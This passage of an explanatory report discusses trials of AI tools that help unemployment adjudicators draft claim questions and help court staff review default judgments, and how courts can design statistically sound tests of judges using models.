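Unlike the Pakistan trial, a trial in Colorado tested people with a model, people alone and the model alone on the same cases. The participants were adjudicators rather than judges. They worked at the state's labour department, deciding whether people who had lost or left a job qualified for unemployment benefits. Eligibility depends partly on why the job ended. If the worker and the employer disagree about that, the adjudicator sends written questions to one or both of them, and the exchange can take weeks.

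In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help adjudicators write these questions. One model reads the claim and suggests topics, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks topics and can add instructions. A second model then drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit.

Both models are versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, which the researchers trained further on past claims handled by the department's most experienced adjudicators. Stronger models existed, but the department required claimants' data to stay on its own system, which ruled out commercial models that run on their owners' servers. A court with confidential files could face the same limit, so a small, older model may be a realistic choice for public bodies even though the best models of 2026 are far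 more capable.

#### The trial and its results

Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and which came first was random. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. They produced 788 drafts of questions, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted midway. Six of the department's quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim and said which would be better to send, without knowing where the drafts came from. The pairs also included the questions the department had originally sent and drafts by the model alone.

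| Drafts compared | What reviewers preferred | Comparisons | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone and the department's original | Model alone 54%, original 31% | 90 | 0.1 |
| Adjudicator alone and the department's original | Adjudicator alone 56%, original 26% | 105 | 0.001 |
| Adjudicator with model and adjudicator alone | No clear preference | 750 | 0.37 |
| Adjudicator with model and model alone | Adjudicator with model | 202 | below 0.001 |

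Without any help from a model, the adjudicators in the trial also wrote better drafts than the original ones used in the first comparison. With the model's help, their drafts were no better than the ones they wrote alone. A department that ran only the first comparison would have concluded that the model wrote better questions than its staff.

Magesh and colleagues infer that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator working under ideal conditions. But reviewers in their study preferred drafts the adjudicators wrote alone to drafts the model wrote alone, which suggests that the model was somewhat worse.

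The tool also saved adjudicators an average of only four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance. Adjudicators with the tool finished a few more of the simplest claims in under two minutes, but on complicated claims, editing the model's draft took as long as the draft had saved. Questionnaires grew slightly, from 3.8 questions to 4.3, which could burden claimants, who have to answer them while waiting for money.

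All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, although only half thought it saved them time.

#### Why a good model made no difference

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations of why the model beat the department's original drafts but did not help the adjudicators in the trial. The eight participants, whom the department chose, may have been better than its average adjudicator. They may have had better working conditions, with no backlog and all the facts on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect).

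The trial can't show whether the participants were unusually skilled or unusually careful. Comparing their drafts with their own everyday work might have shown this, but the researchers left out claims that any of the eight had originally handled.

Under all three explanations, the tool could still help more in ordinary conditions. Magesh and colleagues expect it to be most useful when claims surge and the department hires many inexperienced people. That is plausible, but a hurried adjudicator may also send the model's draft unedited. The draft might still be better than what the department sends now, though the only evidence is the 90 comparisons in the first row of the table.

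#### The adjudicators who gained

Two adjudicators said the model often helped them find topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it (p < 0.001, 96 comparisons). Their drafts were clearly worse than their colleagues' without the model, but the gap disappeared when they used it.

If this holds up, a claimant's chances would depend less on which adjudicator gets the claim. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may especially help less experienced staff. But they grouped people by their answers to a post-trial survey, not by experience, and people who gained from the tool are more likely to say it helped. The 96 comparisons all concern the same two people, so the low p-value is little evidence of how many other adjudicators would gain.

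#### How much the adjudicators relied on the draft

Adjudicators sent the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it about 1% of the time. Magesh and colleagues therefore see no evidence that people relied on it too much or too little. Editing alone is weak evidence of careful checking, since someone can polish a draft's wording without noticing that it omits an important topic. Stronger evidence is that reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones, and that drafts written with the model were no worse than drafts written without it.

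The trial measured the quality of the questions, but not whether better questions led to fewer rounds of letters or more accurate decisions about who should receive benefits.

### The debt collection assistant

Both trials measured quality by what reviewers preferred or whether someone appealed. The experiment with law students on default judgments had a firmer standard, because each case either met a legal requirement or did not. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, explains more fully how the researchers set the correct answers and how the test differed from real court work.

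Three law students independently checked each of 200 cases against the requirements of California law, spending an average of 14 minutes per case. The majority's view was treated as the correct answer. Before any vote, the students agreed in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement. The Pakistani lawyers agreed much less when they compared whole opinions. The correct answers are still human judgments, but on narrow questions, such as whether a document proves the date of the last payment.

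Among 100 cases where the court had granted the creditor a default judgment, the same checks found 37 with errors that the creditor should have had to correct first, four in which the creditor had asked for too much money, and four with defects serious enough that the court should have refused the request. In another random sample of 100 requests, six had serious defects, but the court had rejected none on these grounds.

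#### How the students' errors differed from the court's

The experiment lasted four hours, including 80 minutes of training that a lawyer from the court helped design. Each participant reviewed 12 cases. On average, the assistant raised accuracy by about five percentage points, and the table shows its effect on the most serious defects.

| | Students alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
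| Rejected cases with a serious defect | 79% | 86% |
| Accepted cases without one | 81% | 91% |

Students working alone rejected about one sound case in five on these grounds. Since most cases have no serious defect, much of the assistant's benefit came from preventing these mistaken rejections. The court accepts nearly everything, so the assistant would help its staff mainly if it persuaded them to reject more cases. Students with the assistant did catch more of the serious defects, but they had more time per case than court staff do.

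Worledge and colleagues think the benefit could be larger under the court's shorter time limit, because unaided staff would miss more, although hurried staff may also check the assistant less. Students in both groups also worked from an on-screen checklist of requirements, which the court does not normally use and which may improve accuracy by itself. A court that introduced the assistant and the checklist together might credit the model with gains that came from the checklist.

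#### What the researchers tested without people

The researchers also tested whether the assistant treated defendants differently by race or gender. They replaced the names in 155 cases with names that Americans tend to associate with particular groups, and ran each case eight times. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. This is a good result for the assistant, but outcomes could still differ between groups if court staff follow its advice more often for some groups than for others.

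The assistant uses GPT-4.1, from 2025, the newest model that people used in these three studies. The students used the assistant for one evening. The researchers plan a year-long study with live cases at the court before it adopts the assistant permanently. Over that year, court staff could learn where the assistant tends to go wrong, or they could stop opening the citations.

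## How to design a test of judges and a model together

A court has to make four choices before it tests a model on live cases, and each one limits what the test can find. It has to decide what counts as a correct decision, which ways of deciding to compare, what to randomise and how long to watch. The researchers behind the debt collection assistant plan to run such a test in Los Angeles.

### What counts as correct

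For bail, the court should choose the outcome, such as a new arrest, and the weight *ℓ* on a needless restriction before anyone sees results. In Dane County, the weight determined whether the judge was clearly more accurate than the tool, so someone who picked it afterwards could turn a clear result into an unclear one. Instead of agreeing on a single weight, the court can repeat the test over a range of them, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did.

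No later outcome shows whether a piece of written work was good, so the court needs human reviewers who don't know where each draft came from, as in the Colorado trial. Magesh and colleagues had their reviewers compare pairs of drafts instead of scoring each one against a list of criteria, because a draft can be better in one respect and worse in another. They also cite research suggesting that rankings are more reliable than ratings when quality depends on values. But a ranking doesn't show whether either draft was good enough to send.

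### Which versions to compare

A full test could have a group of cases for each of these:

- the judge alone
- the judge with a score
- the judge with a score and a recommendation
- the judge with a language model's text

The test should use separate groups for the score and the recommendation because a recommendation can change decisions by itself, as Kentucky's records suggest. But each extra version needs thousands more cases, so a court should include only versions it might adopt. The groups should be alike in everything else, including any checklist.

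The test doesn't need a separate group of cases decided by the model alone, because researchers can calculate limits on how well the model would have done, as they did in Dane County.

It is harder to estimate how well judges would do by always following a model when its recommendation doesn't settle the whole decision. A tool may recommend cash bail without naming an amount, for example. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with clinicians, dealt with a similar problem. The researchers simulated clinicians who always followed the AI by sampling decisions that clinicians had made without it, using only those that agreed with its advice. A court could borrow bail amounts from unaided judges in the same way, but those judges chose bail for defendants who worried them, and the amounts might not suit other defendants.

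Researchers could also ask judges to record a decision before they see the advice. That would show directly how often judges switch to good advice (*s*) and resist bad advice (*r*). But recording a decision first can change how people use advice, so the results would apply only to courts where judges do this.

### Whether to randomise cases, judges or courts

Randomising which cases come with the model's advice lets a study compare each judge's decisions with and without it, so differences between judges don't affect the result. But advice in one case can affect decisions in others, which is called spillover. The Dane County judge, for instance, may have learned to apply the tool's logic at hearings without the printout.

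Raji and Liu describe another kind of spillover in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees advice in only some cases may give it less weight than one who sees it every time. In their model, the judge has a default decision for each case. When the tool disagrees, the judge follows it with a probability that grows with the share of earlier cases that came with advice:

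chance of following = *b* + *a* × share of cases with advice

Here *b* is the judge's starting willingness to follow the tool and *a* is how much exposure adds to it. (They differ from the *a* and *b* in the earlier accuracy formulas.) The measured effect on the bail rate is this chance multiplied by *ρ*, the tool's bail rate minus the judge's own.

In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge alone imposed it on 25%, so *ρ* is 11 points. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4, values invented for illustration. A trial that shows the advice in half the cases would find a rise in cash bail of (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) × 11 = 4.4 points. If a court then used the tool in every case, the rise would be (0.2 + 0.4) × 11 = 6.6 points.

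The bias can also go the other way. Judges may stop responding if the tool flags too many defendants as high risk, or if they see it make mistakes. In both cases, the advice influences judges less as they see more of it, so a trial with advice in half the cases overstates the effect of full use. Raji and Liu acknowledge that the effect of seeing mistakes doesn't apply directly to bail, since a judge may not learn the outcome of one case before deciding the next, or at all.

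These are models of how judges might behave, and there is little evidence that real judges behave this way. Raji and Liu reassigned the Dane County cases to imaginary judges who follow these models. Changing how the advised cases were divided among the judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Non-white women were only about 8% of the cases, though, and a tenfold change may be small in absolute terms if the original effect was close to zero. The effects on whether decisions were correct were typically about a tenth as large as the effects on the decisions themselves. The paper is also inconsistent about one simulation. Its main text reports a smaller measured effect for a tool that flags more people, but its appendix reports a larger one.

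Their criticism of the original spillover check is stronger. Imai and colleagues tested whether the order of advised and unadvised cases affected the judge's decisions and found no sign that it did. Reordering the cases leaves the share of cases with advice at one half, so this check can't detect an effect that depends on that share.

To detect it, a trial has to vary the share. Economists do this when they test schemes for job seekers, by giving different areas different proportions of people on the scheme. A court system could randomly assign some judges to see advice in no cases, some in half and some in all, and then make three comparisons:

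- Judges with advice in all cases against judges with none, for the effect of full use.
- The unadvised cases of the half-and-half judges against the cases of judges with none, for learning that carries over.
- The advised cases of the half-and-half judges against the cases of judges with advice in all, for the effect of exposure.

Comparing separate groups of judges, with and without the model, takes many judges. Magesh and colleagues' adjudicators were too few and too different from one another for this, so each one alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. Alternating removes the effect of differences between people but not the effect of learning. An adjudicator who picked up a useful question from the tool in one week could ask it unaided in the next, which may be one reason the trial found no gain.

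Randomising whole courts makes sense when the tool changes more than the judge's decision. In Virginia, lawyers could see the score while they negotiated pleas, so a trial that hid it only from some judges would have missed any effect on those negotiations. But there are few courts to randomise. The court system also has to record outcomes for the same units that it randomises. Pakistan's counts were by district, so they did not give outcomes for each judge.

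### How long to follow use

Virginia's judges used their tool most in its first two years, so a one-year trial there would have overstated its lasting influence. With language models, trials may most need to track how much people check the output. Magesh and colleagues suggest longer studies that measure whether people edit drafts less over time, as well as the number of rounds of questions, the time to a decision and the number of appeals.

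A court can keep measuring a tool's effect after adopting it by withholding the advice in a small random share of cases. If the court hears 10,000 cases a year and withholds advice in 1,000, it could reliably detect a difference of about four percentage points in how often judges agree with the tool with and without its advice. A change in judges' error rate would have to be about twice as large to be detected, so the court would notice the tool losing influence sooner than it noticed judges getting worse. Errors also take longer to measure because the court must wait to see whether defendants succeed or fail. The Dane County researchers followed each defendant for two years.

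### How many cases a trial needs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of cases for each group:

cases per group = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the error rate and *d* is the change the trial should be able to detect. The factor of 16 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 30% to 27% takes 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.03², or about 3,700 cases in each group.

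If the trial randomises judges, it needs more cases, because cases decided by the same judge are not independent. The intra-judge correlation measures how similar they are, and a value of 0.02 means that 2% of the variation in errors is between judges. The required number of cases is multiplied by 1 + (cases per judge − 1) × correlation. With 100 cases per judge, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, which brings the total to about 11,100 cases.

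| What the trial randomises | Cases per judge | Correlation | Cases per group | Judges per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | any | – | 3,700 | – |
| Judges | 20 | 0.02 | 5,200 | 258 |
| Judges | 100 | 0.02 | 11,100 | 112 |
| Judges | 500 | 0.02 | 41,000 | 82 |
| Judges | 100 | 0.10 | 40,700 | 407 |

Giving each judge more cases soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.02, the trial needs about 75 judges in each group however many cases they hear. The mid-Atlantic city had 62 judges, so it could not have run this trial by randomising judges, but its nearly 38,000 cases in three and a half years would be plenty for randomising cases.

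All of these figures are approximations that ignore hidden outcomes. A bail court can't count its false positives, so it has to use the Dane County scores of 1, −*ℓ* or 0. These scores vary more than a simple count of errors would, because the two groups will differ by chance in how many harmless defendants they contain. At equal weights, the Dane County counts give a variance of about 0.66, compared with 0.21 for a visible error rate of 30%. Replacing *p* × (1 − *p*) with 0.66 raises the requirement from 3,700 to about 11,700 cases per group, even when the trial randomises cases. Adjusting for age and criminal record would reduce the requirement somewhat.

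By the same calculation, the published Dane County data, with about 945 cases per group, could reliably detect a change in the error rate only if it were about 10 points or more. The full trial, about two and a half times as large, could detect a change of about 7 points.

### What each kind of study can establish

| Study | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or validation study | How accurate the model is alone, and on which cases it fails | What judges do with it |
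| Vignette experiment (judges decide the same written cases) | How judges respond to different versions of the advice, and whether they can tell good advice from bad | Whether they do the same with real defendants and a full caseload |
| Case-randomised trial | Whether advice changes judges' errors in a working court | The effect of using it in every case, if there is spillover |
| Judge comparison | Which judges do better or worse than the model at the same release rate | How they would decide without the advice, if all of them have it |
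| Cut-off study | How a label or recommendation changes decisions for people near the cut-off | Its effect on everyone else, and usually whether the decisions were right |
| Staggered rollout (courts adopt the tool at different, randomly chosen dates) | The effect of full use on a whole court, and how it changes over time | Which part of the change caused the effect, and small effects when there are few courts |

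A vignette experiment is the cheapest way to involve judges, and researchers can use cases whose answers they know. It also needs far fewer people. The sepsis experiment aimed for 250 clinicians, who each decided four cases, with two more optional. Its designers allowed for correlations of 0.1 to 0.4, which matter less when each person decides few cases, but planned to detect only a fairly large effect, roughly the size of a rise from 50% to 64% good decisions.

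Vignettes can mislead researchers if they leave out part of the problem. *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, warns that participants who get only part of a decision problem will fill in the rest differently. If a bail vignette doesn't explain how bad a needless detention is, one judge may detain more people than another because their values differ, and researchers could mistake this for a difference in skill. Stating how bad each kind of error is prevents this mistake in the experiment, but it also removes one of the things judges disagree about in court.

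A sensible order is to use vignettes to choose between versions of the advice, then test the best one or two in a trial that randomises cases, and then stagger the rollout if the trial finds a benefit.

### What a standalone test is still good for

Testing the model alone costs little and can save a court from running a trial that cannot succeed. Consulting the model can raise a judge's accuracy by at most *m*, the share of cases in which only the model is right. Suppose a comparison with past decisions shows that *m* is four cases in 100. If judges accept 40% of that good advice, they gain 1.6 points, and if they lose one point by following bad advice, the net gain is 0.6. Detecting a gain that small would take nearly 300,000 cases per group. In bail, *m* is uncertain because the outcomes of detained defendants are unknown, but even a rough upper limit can rule out a weak tool. Virginia's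 sentencing tool, which ranked offenders only a little better than chance, might have been rejected this way.

A court can also easily rerun a standalone test each time a supplier updates a language model, which it could not do with a trial of judges using the model. If the new version fails on the same kinds of case as the old one, the results of the earlier trial are more likely to apply.

A standalone test helps a trial most by showing where the model's errors fall. Prediction mistakes by New York's judges were concentrated among the safest and riskiest defendants, so advice on the people in between may add little except noise. If the whole three-point improvement comes from a fifth of the cases, the improvement within that fifth is 15 points. A trial limited to those cases needs only about 470 per group instead of 11,700, assuming the scores vary as much as they did in Dane County. The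 court has to choose the fifth before the trial starts, because in a large enough set of results some group will always seem to have benefited.
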